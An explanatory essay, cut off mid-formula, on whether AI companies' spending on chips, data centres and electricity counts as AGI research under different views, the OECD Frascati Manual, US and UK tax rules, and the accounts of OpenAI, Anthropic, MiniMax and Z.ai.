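# Does investment in computing power and energy count as AGI research, or only as an input to it?

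## From power plant to research result: what is being classified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one, and they and their suppliers spend very large sums on chips, data centres and electricity. Commentators often cite this spending as evidence that AGI is getting closer. Whether it counts as AGI research or only as an input to it depends on what "research" covers and what people use the chips for. A grid connection, for example, is not obviously research, even if researchers will one day depend on it.

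Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The looser sense in the opening sentence is enough for most purposes. The choice of definition matters when describing progress towards AGI, because an advance can bring AI much closer to meeting one definition but only slightly closer to meeting another.

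"Compute" is ambiguous too. Bengio and colleagues point out that it can mean a quantity of calculation, the chips that do it, or the whole bundle of hardware, software and infrastructure. Below, compute means the calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), chip-hours or dollars. Infrastructure means the physical assets that supply it: chips, networks, buildings, grid connections and power plants. The word's ambiguity probably causes some of the confusion about AGI spending. For example, "compute drives AI progress" may be true of the calculation researchers use but false of the calculation customers use, and a reader who takes compute to mean data centres will read it as a claim about buildings.

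Developers train a model by running it on examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The run that produces the released version is the final training run. Before it, companies test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Compute used to try things out is experiment compute. Inference is running a model after training, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the company's own engineers.

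Training and inference are harder to separate in practice, as *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, notes. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, requires the model to make many attempts, each of which uses inference. Generating artificial data also uses inference. Equating inference with serving customers therefore misses some research. Whether training counts as research is one of the main disputes, so equating the two assumes an answer.

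### The chain

*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) describes the AI industry as a stack: energy at the bottom, then chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia and so has an incentive to stress the lower layers, but his account is a fair guide to what the money buys. For classification, however, it leaves out a step between infrastructure and models, where someone decides what the machines will do. A more useful chain runs from power supply to building, chips, chip-hours, workload and result.

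A company that spends money on a power supply gains the ability to draw electricity, perhaps for decades, but no computation has happened yet. Spending on the building covers land, construction, cooling and the networks that join thousands of processors into one machine. Spending on chips buys the processors. All of this is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on assets that last more than a year.

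Often one company owns these assets and another uses them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. The cloud provider pays for the data centre and recovers the money through the developer's rent, so adding the construction bill to the rent counts the same machines twice.

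What the developer rents is chip-hours: one chip, available for one hour. Nothing about a chip-hour marks it as research. Nor does it contain a fixed amount of calculation, since

```
FLOP per chip-hour = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600
```

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip achieves on useful work. Denain and Wu use this relation to turn estimates of training compute into dollars. Take an imaginary chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At 30% utilisation it performs about 1.1 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and at 10% about a third of that, for the same rent. Final training runs tend towards the higher figure because engineers work hard to keep the chips busy. Experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. "What share of the compute went to research?" can therefore have one answer in dollars and a lower one in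 FLOP.

A chip-hour has no definite purpose until it is assigned a workload, the job that the chips perform. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer that divides one stock of compute among customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. A chip used for one of these is unavailable for the others. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If that is right, nobody can classify a chip by inspecting it or by asking why the company bought it. The interchangeability has limits, though, since Anthropic warns in the same filing that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change. The design of a data centre built for training gives some evidence of its intended purpose,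 but doesn't establish what its chips are actually used for.

At the end of the chain is the result: a better model, a method that works, or the knowledge that a method does not.

Power capacity and construction are the parts of this chain that outsiders can observe most easily, because they are hard to hide, but outsiders can learn the least about research from them. Epoch AI builds its estimates partly from power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. Developers seldom disclose how they divide their compute among workloads. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. People use infrastructure figures as a stand-in for research in public argument, probably in large part because those are the figures they have.

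### Three meanings of "count"

"Does it count as AGI research?" combines three questions, about spending (did the money go to research?), activity (is anyone doing research?) and progress (has anyone learned something that brings AGI closer?). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, defines research and development as an activity, namely creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or devise new applications of it. People who cite infrastructure budgets as a sign of AGI usually mean progress.

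Whether a cluster, a large group of chips wired together as one machine, counts as research can depend on whether we are classifying spending, activity or results. Suppose a company builds one for its researchers, but the grid connection comes late and the machine stands idle for a year. The finance department could honestly say that the company spent the money on research, because it bought the cluster for researchers. Yet nobody has done any research on it or learned anything about AI from it. In the second year the power arrives, researchers run experiments on half of the chip-hours, and every idea they try fails. This is research activity by any standard, and the researchers have learned what to avoid, but the company's best model has not improved. Meanwhile, a rival that spends very little on a few rented chips finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, making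 more progress than the first company.

Even where the chips do run research, progress need not keep pace with spending. In Gan's model a developer's capability advances at the rate

```
pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε
```

Here K is the developer's stock of compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) reflects how much the current model, at capability level F, helps with the research. The exponent ε lies between 0 and 1. If x is zero, the pace is zero however large K is. With ε at one half, the value in Gan's scenario, doubling the research compute raises the pace by only about 41%. Gan assumes this exponent rather than measuring it, so the 41% is an illustration, but with any exponent below 1, doubling the research compute less than doubles the pace.

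Real research at an AI company can have little to do with AGI, such as work that makes a video generator cheaper to run. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies with products have to devote much of their research to product features. For this reason alone, an estimate of AGI research spending that starts from a company's whole research budget is likely to be too high.

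The classification matters to forecasters because they use trends in compute and investment to predict AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty about how investment will translate into capability. A forecaster who enters the same chips once as hardware and again as research effort may count them twice. This mistake is easy to make in a model that uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

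### Where research begins: three views

On what can be called the input-only view, infrastructure is never research, whatever runs on it. Only part of the workload counts as research: choosing what to try, writing the experiment and working out what the outcome means. Electricity and chip-hours are inputs that research needs but that produce no knowledge by themselves. The best argument for this view is that the same chip-hour can yield a discovery or nothing, depending on the idea being tested, so the chip-hour cannot be what makes the work research. The history of the field gives the argument some support. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Sutskever treats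 ideas and the means of carrying them out as separate bottlenecks, and contrasts sending researchers off to find something new with simply getting more data and compute.

The use-based view counts infrastructure as research in proportion to the chip-hours assigned to research. If experiments take a third of a cluster's chip-hours this year, then a third of this year's cost of chips, building and power is a research cost. The argument for this is that AI experiments consist largely of computation, and a chemist's research budget includes the reagents and a share of the instruments. If AI research budgets left out computation, a group that runs thousands of experiments would look the same as one that runs ten with the same number of staff. The rule also excludes compute used for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a global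 total is a poor guide to what their researchers have to work with. Sutskever applies similar reasoning when defending SSI, which has raised far less money than its rivals. He argues that much of their compute goes to inference, so the fair comparison is "what's actually left for research". That argument is convenient for the head of a smaller company, but the subtraction is sound. It is also consistent with the remarks about AlexNet, which concern what limits discovery and not how to compare budgets.

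People who hold the scale-as-research view say research starts earlier, with the chips or even the building, provided that the aim is to reach a scale nobody has tried. They argue that some facts about AI can be learned only at that scale. A method that wins in small tests may lose its advantage in large ones, which Epoch AI gives as a reason why experiments often need a lot of compute. Patel suggested to Sutskever that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people came to build on it because it held up at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, goes further. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Patel about a hypothesis from 2017 that clever techniques matter little and a handful of factors, beginning with raw compute, matter a great deal. If the hypothesis is right, finding out what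 happens at the next scale is the field's central experiment, and the cluster is the apparatus for it, much as an accelerator is for particle physicists.

Amodei's hypothesis supports this view less than it first appears to. People have to work out several of its seven factors through ordinary research, including a broad distribution of data, a training objective that keeps working at scale, and numerical stability. The hypothesis is also about what causes progress, so someone can accept that more compute produces better models and still deny that buying compute is research. Sutskever observes that companies like scaling up pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, because it is a low-risk investment and they know they will get something for their money. A larger run resembles an experiment less when the company can reliably predict its outcome.

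Some of the disagreement arises because the three views answer different questions. The input-only view is mainly about activity, the use-based view is mainly about spending, and defenders of scale rely on progress. The idle cluster helps show where they still disagree. Under both the input-only and use-based views, no research happens during the idle year. A defender of scale would agree if the cluster copies an existing one, but if it is the largest of its kind, its engineers may have learned something about building such machines. Once the power is on, everyone accepts that the people designing experiments are doing research, and the remaining dispute is whether the chip-hours count too. Those of the final training run are the hardest to classify, because that run could be the last and largest experiment or the first step of manufacturing. The use-based view has the same problem, because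 nobody can calculate the proportion of research use without first deciding whether that run is research.

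## The rule in official statistics and tax law: the Frascati Manual

Government statisticians have been deciding where research stops and production starts since 1963, when national experts met in Frascati, Italy, and agreed on a standard way to survey research and development (R&D). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published the current edition of the Frascati Manual in 2015. Non-member countries also use the manual, and the international rules for national accounts use its definition of R&D. It predates today's large language models, so applying it to an AI company takes some interpretation.

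### What makes an activity R&D

The Frascati Manual counts an activity as R&D only if it meets five criteria: it must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. For a business, "novel" means that the findings are new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so copying a competitor does not count. This criterion is hard to apply in AI because developers keep many of their methods secret. A company could spend heavily on rediscovering something that a rival has used for a year, and statisticians would be unable to tell that the work was not novel.

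"Creative" means that the project aims at new concepts or ideas, not a routine change. The OECD adds that this takes human input, so every R&D project needs a researcher. Read literally, that rules out a project that an AI system designs and runs entirely by itself. "Uncertain" means that at the outset nobody can say exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money the project will take. "Systematic" means that someone has planned and budgeted the work and keeps records. The last criterion is that other researchers must be able to use or repeat the result. Those researchers can all be inside the company, so the work can be kept secret. A failed experiment counts as much as a successful one.

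The OECD sorts R&D into three types by the expected use of the results. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces some more, to make new or better products and processes. All three count as R&D, so an AI company can report a large R&D figure without doing any basic research.

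Experimental development is narrower than product development, which covers the whole path from first idea to market. Experimental development ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria. In its discussion of defence and aerospace, the OECD concedes that finding this point takes "engineering judgement".

Suppose a researcher trains ten small models to find out whether a change to a model's design lets it learn from less data. If nobody in the industry uses the change yet and the researcher writes up the results, the experiment easily qualifies as R&D. The type of R&D depends on the motive, even though the chips do the same calculation in each case. It is basic research if the aim is to understand how such models learn, applied research if the aim is cheaper training, and experimental development if the company wants to build the change into its next product.

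The Frascati Manual does not count serving customers as R&D. It excludes data processing unless the work belongs to a project to develop new methods of data processing, and answering a customer's question is routine data processing. Studying the conversations later doesn't change this, because the OECD excludes data collected for other purposes even when researchers use them. One possible exception is a model released as an experiment. A pilot plant, a trial factory for testing a process, can sell its output and still count as R&D if its primary purpose is non-commercial. By analogy, a company that releases an experimental model mainly to learn how it behaves could count the cost of running it as R&D, even if users pay, until the model becomes an ordinary product.

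The final training run is harder to classify, because several of the manual's rules could apply to it and they give different answers. Building and testing a prototype is R&D until the developer has made the necessary changes and finished testing. A final training run produces something like a prototype, which the company then tests and adjusts. But the OECD excludes pre-production work, which is no longer novel and consists of routine development of an integrated system. It gives the example of a fighter aircraft that has already succeeded in flight tests. Building a batch of them for operational trials is not R&D, however much it costs. If a company has settled every design decision in smaller experiments, its final run looks a lot like that batch.

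The Frascati Manual also covers costly first examples, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, and counts only the additional costs due to their experimental nature as R&D. Such a station may use mostly existing technology, and it will generate electricity for sale as well as data for engineers. For a training run, the same rule might count extra measurements and restarts as R&D but exclude most of the compute.

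The prototype rule probably fits best, since copying a finished model costs almost nothing and there is no separate manufacturing stage that could include the training run. Even so, the OECD includes prototypes only while the primary objective is further improvement, and an AI company sells its prototype. The rule for software can help decide individual cases, since a software project is R&D only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance. By that test, a company has a good claim to count a training run as R&D if it does not know whether its new training method will work at full size, but a weak claim if it repeats last year's method with more chips.

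### How buildings, chips and electricity enter the total

After deciding which activities are R&D, statisticians calculate their cost by adding up everything a company spends on performing them during the year, divided into two groups.

Current costs cover what the company uses up within the year, including salaries, materials, water, electricity, and rent for buildings and equipment. If the electricity bill also covers other activities, the company counts only the research share. It leaves out interest payments, which can be large for a data centre built with borrowed money.

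Capital costs cover longer-lived assets: land and buildings, machinery and equipment, software, and intellectual property such as patents. The company reports their full price for the period in which it buys them. It must leave out depreciation, the charge by which accountants spread an asset's price over its life, because including it would count the same asset twice. Eurostat's *Capital expenditure for R & D* (2022), a glossary entry from the European Union's statistics office, gives the same rule, taken from the manual's 2002 edition.

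The rule can have odd results, as in the OECD's example of a company whose only R&D-related activity in a year is to pay for a building that it will use for research later. The statistics count the purchase as R&D performed that year and leave out the building's use in later years. Likewise, statisticians would record the highest R&D spending on the previous section's idle cluster in the year when nobody could switch it on. They can defend this as bookkeeping, because a purchase is easy to trace, whereas the yearly cost of using an asset is an estimate. But official R&D spending can therefore jump without a similar increase in research.

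National accountants instead replace the purchase price with an estimate of the yearly cost of using existing assets. They also treat software as a separate category of investment, and in 2015 the OECD noted that countries had so far kept software R&D in that category to avoid counting it twice. Some AI research may therefore appear in national accounts as software rather than R&D.

Many AI clusters serve both researchers and customers. If a company knows the research share when it buys the asset, it counts that share of the price as R&D. If it doesn't know the share, and no single use predominates, it should divide the cost on a reasonable basis, such as the share of time or floor space given to R&D, or the share of the facility's users who are R&D staff. The OECD gives computers as an example of such an asset.

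Headcount works badly for AI. If 1,000 employees use a $10 billion cluster and 600 of them are researchers, dividing by headcount counts $6 billion of the price as R&D. But if the researchers' experiments take only 30% of the chip-hours, because customers' requests take the rest, dividing by machine time counts $3 billion. The OECD also gives no explicit instruction for cases where the research share is unknown and another use clearly predominates, and a company could take this as permission to report nothing.

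The OECD tells organisations to count only what they can specifically identify as capital for R&D. This applies even to large assets that are the "first of their kind", for which it notes that organisations may be inclined to report all the construction costs. A company therefore can't count a whole cluster as R&D capital just because it is built at a new scale, even if it is the largest in the world. For assets, then, official statistics follow the use-based view, but they go by the use a company expects when it buys the chips, not by how the chips are later used.

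### Who reports the money

The OECD strongly recommends collecting figures from whoever performs the research rather than whoever pays for it. The performer knows whether the money went on R&D, in which year, and where it came from, while the funder knows only what it paid, which may include the supplier's depreciation and profit. A country's headline figure, gross domestic expenditure on R&D, is the sum of the performers' reports. If one company hires another to do research, the total includes the second company's costs. The first company reports its payment separately, as funding for outside research, and statisticians leave it out of the total.

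Renting computers is different from buying research. An AI company that rents chips and runs its own experiments on them is the performer, and the rent is one of its costs. The cloud provider is selling a service, which does not count as performing R&D unless the contract requires the provider's own staff to deliver a research result. The OECD admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, and that could well be the case where a provider and an AI developer design a new kind of cluster together.

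A hypothetical data centre shows how much ownership matters. It costs $10 billion, opens at the start of year 1 and lasts five years. Running it costs another $0.5 billion a year, mostly for electricity. Researchers use 30% of its chip-hours throughout, and the company knows this in advance. In the rental version, a cloud provider buys the same data centre and charges the company $2.8 billion a year, or $14 billion over five years. That covers the purchase, the running costs and $1.5 billion of interest and profit.

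| Who reports | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, if it owns the data centre | $3.15bn | $0.15bn | $3.75bn |
| AI company, if it rents | $0.84bn | $0.84bn | $4.20bn |
| Cloud provider, if the AI company rents | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The owner reports 30% of the purchase price in year 1, plus 30% of the running costs every year. The renter reports 30% of the rent as a current cost. Although both do the same research, the owner appears to do almost four times as much in year 1. Over five years, the renter appears to do slightly more because its rent includes a share of the provider's interest and profit.

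The R&D total excludes the provider's $10 billion. Adding 30% of that $10 billion to the AI company's share of the rent would give $7.2 billion and count $3 billion of hardware twice. Reporting the construction cost as research spending would be even further off.

Suppose that in year 3 the company moves more chips to research, raising the share from 30% to 60%. The renter's figure doubles to $1.68 billion. The owner's rises only from $0.15 billion to $0.3 billion, because the owner has already reported the hardware. Selling the data centre would not lower the owner's figures, since the OECD tells statisticians not to revise them. Ideally, statisticians would leave out the sale price if the buyer were another research performer in the same country.

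According to Epoch AI's estimates, leading developers rent most of their chips, so their research compute should enter official statistics gradually, as rent. If they switched to building their own data centres, their reported R&D would rise sharply even if their research stayed the same.

### What tax law counts

Tax law instead determines which costs the government subsidises or lets companies deduct sooner, so a cost can be ineligible for a tax credit and still be a research cost in any ordinary sense. US law has separate rules for the deduction and the credit.

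The deduction is in section 174A of the tax code, which applies to tax years beginning after 2024. From 2022, companies had to spread domestic research costs over five years, but the US National Science Foundation's page *Section 174 updates* explains that they can again deduct them at once. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures*, reverses the Frascati treatment of assets. Buying land, or property that loses value over time, is not a research expenditure, but the depreciation on such property is.

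In practice, the two methods may give similar deductions for chips. The 2025 law that created section 174A also made 100% bonus depreciation permanent, as Maureen Leddy of Checkpoint News reported, so companies can deduct the full price of qualifying equipment in the first year. Whether the chips are used for research therefore makes little difference, at least to the deduction.

Section 174A also treats any spending on software development as research expenditure. This is far broader than the Frascati rule because it requires no technological advance. The section does not specify whether a trained model is software, but if it is, a final training run seems to qualify even when its outcome is predictable.

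The research credit is more valuable because it reduces the tax bill itself, but it is also stricter. Under the simpler of two methods in PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, a company gets a credit for 14% of its qualifying expenses above half their average for the previous three years. Wages and supplies can qualify, but "supplies" excludes land and depreciable property, so a company gets no credit for buying chips or a data centre. Payments for the right to use someone else's computers can qualify.

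A 1989 Treasury regulation severely limits this last category. Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user. An AI company that rents the whole data centre in the example fails the last condition. If it ran the same experiments on machines shared with many other customers, the $0.84 billion of research rent might qualify. At 14%, that could be worth up to about $118 million in the first year.

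The regulation dates from when companies bought time on mainframes. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, a 2026 article by tax specialists at the accounting firm KPMG, explains that Congress kept the credit for rented computers in 1986 to help small businesses that could not afford their own. The rule has not been revised since 1989, and neither "computer" nor "primary user" is defined for the purposes of the credit. An AI company's claim could depend on what counts as the computer. A developer that has a server to itself is probably the primary user if the computer is that server, but probably not if the computer is the provider's whole cloud.

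According to GovInfo's *Credit for increasing research activities*, a company also loses the computer-rental credit to the extent that others pay it for the right to use substantially identical property. This could affect AI developers, which sell access to models that run on the same kinds of chips as their experiments. Selling that access seems more like selling a service than renting out computers, but the clause doesn't settle the question.

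Whether electricity earns the credit is also uncertain. The IRS normally treats it as overhead, which doesn't, but makes an exception where the special character of the research requires extraordinary extra power, as with lasers or nuclear research. A training cluster uses extraordinary amounts of power, but chips that serve customers also use a great deal, so the IRS could argue that the demand comes from the equipment and not from the research.

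For the final training run, the main obstacle to claiming the tax credit is a requirement in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, that substantially all of the research activities form part of a process of experimentation. A company has a better case if the run compares alternatives or tests an uncertain method than if it carries out a finished plan. The statute also excludes research after commercial production begins. That should not affect the run itself, but it could affect further training of a model already on sale, unless the company can show that the new version is a separate product. Research outside the United States does not qualify, and it isn't obvious where an experiment takes place when a researcher in California runs it on chips in Norway.

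British tax relief for research and development covers cloud computing and data licences for accounting periods that started on or after 1 April 2023. Before that, according to the magazine Tax Adviser, the tax authority HMRC regarded hosting as more like digital rental than software, and hosting did not qualify. Capital expenditure still does not qualify for this relief, so a company that buys its chips can claim for the power its research uses but not for the chips.

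Under HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual*, cloud costs qualify when the company uses the services in activities that directly contribute to resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The 2023 statute, in its part on *R&D expenditure on data and cloud computing*, excludes the costs of certain indirect supporting activities. The test depends much more on what the company does with the machines than on whether it shares them, so the renter in the example could plausibly claim for its 30%. HMRC accepts a reasonable division of mixed costs and has suggested staff hours as one possible basis. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, took up that suggestion in its questions about the guidance. Staff hours have the same weakness as headcount, since one researcher can start a job that occupies thousands of chips for a week.

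The word "directly" leaves the largest bills open to argument. The cloud bill for a final training run should not qualify if earlier experiments have already resolved the uncertainty, but the whole bill could qualify if the open question is whether a method works at full size, since the run is the only way to answer it. Generating artificial training data is harder to classify. A company testing a new way to generate such data has a direct claim, but one that uses an established method to fill a training set may only be preparing materials for later research.

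## What AI companies book as research: OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

A company's accounts contain another figure for research. Accounting standards set the rules for the R&D line, and managers decide much of what those rules leave open. Outsiders used to rely mostly on press reports for AI developers' figures, but better ones have appeared since the start of 2026. A journalist obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, Anthropic published a prospectus for its share sale, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish prospectuses when they listed in Hong Kong.

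### OpenAI's research expense

The OpenAI figures come from Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry, but these are audited numbers and the Financial Times verified them independently. In billions of dollars:

| Expense | 2024 | 2025 | Part of 2025 paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
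| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

R&D was the largest expense in both years, although it fell from 63% of all costs to 56%. OpenAI sorts these costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is what a company spends on delivering the products it sells, including the computing used to answer paying customers. Time on the same rented chip can therefore be booked as R&D or as cost of revenue depending on what the chip is used for, which matches the use-based view.

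Of the $19.18 billion, $10.59 billion (55%) went to Microsoft. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models, an inference from the label "research and development" and the identity of the supplier. The inference is reasonable because OpenAI has long rented computing from Microsoft, but "training" would then have to include small tests and failed experiments as well as the runs that produced released models. The other $8.59 billion presumably paid for staff and for computing from other suppliers. In US accounts, R&D expense includes the shares that research staff receive as pay, so it can rise because newly granted shares are worth more, even if the amount of research stays the same.

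Counting everything OpenAI paid Microsoft as research spending would overstate the research part by more than 60%. The $6.05 billion of those payments listed under cost of revenue may not all have been for computing, because the two companies also had a revenue-sharing agreement.

OpenAI's losses are an even worse guide. Zitron reports a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, far more than the company's operating loss of $20.92 billion. The main reason is a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, part of which fell on other holders. None of that charge was spending on chips or researchers. Anthropic's accounts include a similar charge. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of expense came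 from revaluing financial instruments.

### When the company buys the chips

A company that rents chips records the cost roughly as it uses them. A company that buys chips has to follow a 1974 rule that is now in ASC 730, the part of US accounting standards that covers R&D.

ASC 730 generally requires companies to expense R&D immediately rather than record it as an asset, because its future benefits are so uncertain. Equipment and buildings are an exception if they have an "alternative future use", either in another research project or elsewhere in the business. The company then records them as assets and spreads the price over their useful life. Each year's depreciation is an R&D cost to the extent that the company used them for R&D that year. If the equipment is for one particular project and has no other use, the full price becomes an R&D expense immediately.

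AI chips will nearly always have an alternative future use. When an experiment ends, the developer can give the chips to another team or use them to serve customers, and the building and grid connection are at least as reusable. A prototype chip ordered for a single test, with no use afterwards, would go straight into R&D expense. Slightly oddly, then, a company counts more of the hardware's price as research at purchase when the hardware is less useful in general.

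The $10 billion data centre from the previous section lasts five years, costs $0.5 billion a year to run and uses 30% of its chip-hours for research. Under ASC 730, the owner charges $2 billion of depreciation a year (assuming equal instalments). Its annual R&D expense is 30% of the depreciation and running costs, or $0.75 billion. Under the Frascati rule, the figure was $3.15 billion in the first year and $0.15 billion in each later year. Both methods total $3.75 billion over the five years if the research share stays at 30%. If the owner raises that share to 60% in year 3, annual R&D expense under ASC 730 rises from $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion, while the Frascati figure rises from $0.15 billion to $0.3 billion. A finished cluster that still has no grid connection adds nothing to R&D expense under ASC 730, because depreciation normally starts only when an asset is ready for use.

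A company's accounts are a better guide than official statistics to how much research it did in a given year, but they are still a rough one. ASC 730 requires a "reasonable" allocation of indirect costs and lets the company choose the method. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary written before Anthropic's prospectus was public, stresses how much of a prospectus depends on the judgement of the company that files it.

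A final training run qualifies as R&D more easily under ASC 730 than under the Frascati Manual. ASC 730 counts the design, construction and testing of prototypes before production as development, and excludes routine changes to existing products. A company can therefore make a good case for booking a final run as R&D, and OpenAI does so if Zitron's reading of the Microsoft payments is right. Separate rules for software could in principle make some of the cost an asset instead of an expense, but the size of OpenAI's R&D expense suggests that this doesn't happen on a large scale. ASC 730 requires only a single total for research and development, so a company can comply without disclosing how much was research in the narrower sense.

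### Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure"

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, has the industry code for packaged software on its cover. The prospectus lists "compute and infrastructure" as a separate expense, which EconoTimes gives as $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Anthropic updated the prospectus on 2 November with third-quarter results. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined and about 56% of the quarter's operating expenses.

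Anthropic's label describes what the company bought, whereas OpenAI's labels describe what the money was for, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's compute line is broader than OpenAI's R&D expense because it includes computing for customers. An R&D line without computing would be too narrow, since it would consist mostly of staff. The word "infrastructure" may also mislead. An expense line covers what a company used up during the period, such as rent, power and depreciation, and would not include the construction bill for a new data centre.

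Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to R&D and that, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. That is more than $4.5 billion for R&D and less than $3 billion for customers. Outsiders knew much less before, and these figures weaken the complaint that nobody can tell from the accounts what the computing was for. But the R&D share could still be anything from just over half to well over two-thirds. A single R&D share also doesn't show how much went to final training runs, experiments, safety research, or the AI agents that write code for Anthropic's own engineers.

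Any such split is partly an estimate, because the same chips do all of this work. Price differences make it harder. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. According to the update, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Some of the increase in compute spending therefore reflects higher prices per chip-hour rather than more chip-hours.

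Anthropic also has to decide how to divide the extra cost of short-term compute between research and serving customers. Suppose that short-term compute costs one and a half times as much as long-term compute, that all $5.0 billion of it is in the compute line, and that research takes 60% of the chip-hours. At long-term prices, the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion, so Anthropic would have paid a premium of about $1.7 billion. If it charges research the average price, research compute costs 60% of the $9.86 billion total, or $5.9 billion. If it assigns the whole premium to serving customers, on the grounds that it rented the extra chips only to meet their demand, research compute costs $4.9 billion. The allocation method alone changes the quarter's research compute cost by about $1 billion.

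Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last almost 23 years. Part of it is for Anthropic Direct, dedicated infrastructure that the company expects to replace some of its short-term rentals. The total is the largest number in the prospectus and the hardest to interpret as research, because it consists of promises to pay for future capacity that nobody has assigned to a workload yet. Anthropic probably doesn't know how it will divide that capacity in ten years' time.

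Rijo notes that the third-quarter figures are unaudited. Anthropic was still amending the prospectus on 17 November, the date of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Research compute at four companies

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic divide their spending. It used the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic it used press reports from before the company filed, and it calls the result somewhat speculative. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models, and Epoch AI calculated from a reported profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on serving customers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate covers OpenAI's spending in 2024.

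| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

In the years covered, all four companies used most of their computing for research rather than for running products such as chatbots. The ranking by share is less meaningful. Z.ai comes first because it had few customers to serve, with revenue of only $27 million in that half-year. If its products had suddenly become popular, its research share would have fallen even if it had kept running the same experiments. The OpenAI row also leaves out whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that computing would lower research's share.

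In both prospectuses, the share of spending that counts as research also depends heavily on whether computing is included. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in those nine months, out of total expenses of $314 million. On the input-only view, only human work is research, so MiniMax's research spending was at most that $48 million, or 15% of expenses. The use-based view adds the $142 million of R&D compute, which raises the maximum to 61%. For Z.ai, the maximums are 23% and 82%. The true shares are lower, since not every employee is a researcher, but the gap between the two views is much bigger than any plausible error in the accounts.

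### How much goes to final training runs

If final training runs took most of the R&D compute, the answer under the use-based view would depend almost entirely on whether those runs count as research. Denain and Wu set out to measure the share of R&D compute that went to final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

They had two sets of numbers to compare. The Chinese companies' R&D compute spending comes from their prospectuses: $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. The cost of the final runs is an estimate, since neither company publishes it. Denain and Wu took each released model, estimated the number of operations that its training needed, and converted this into dollars:

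```
cost = FLOP / (FLOP per chip-hour)
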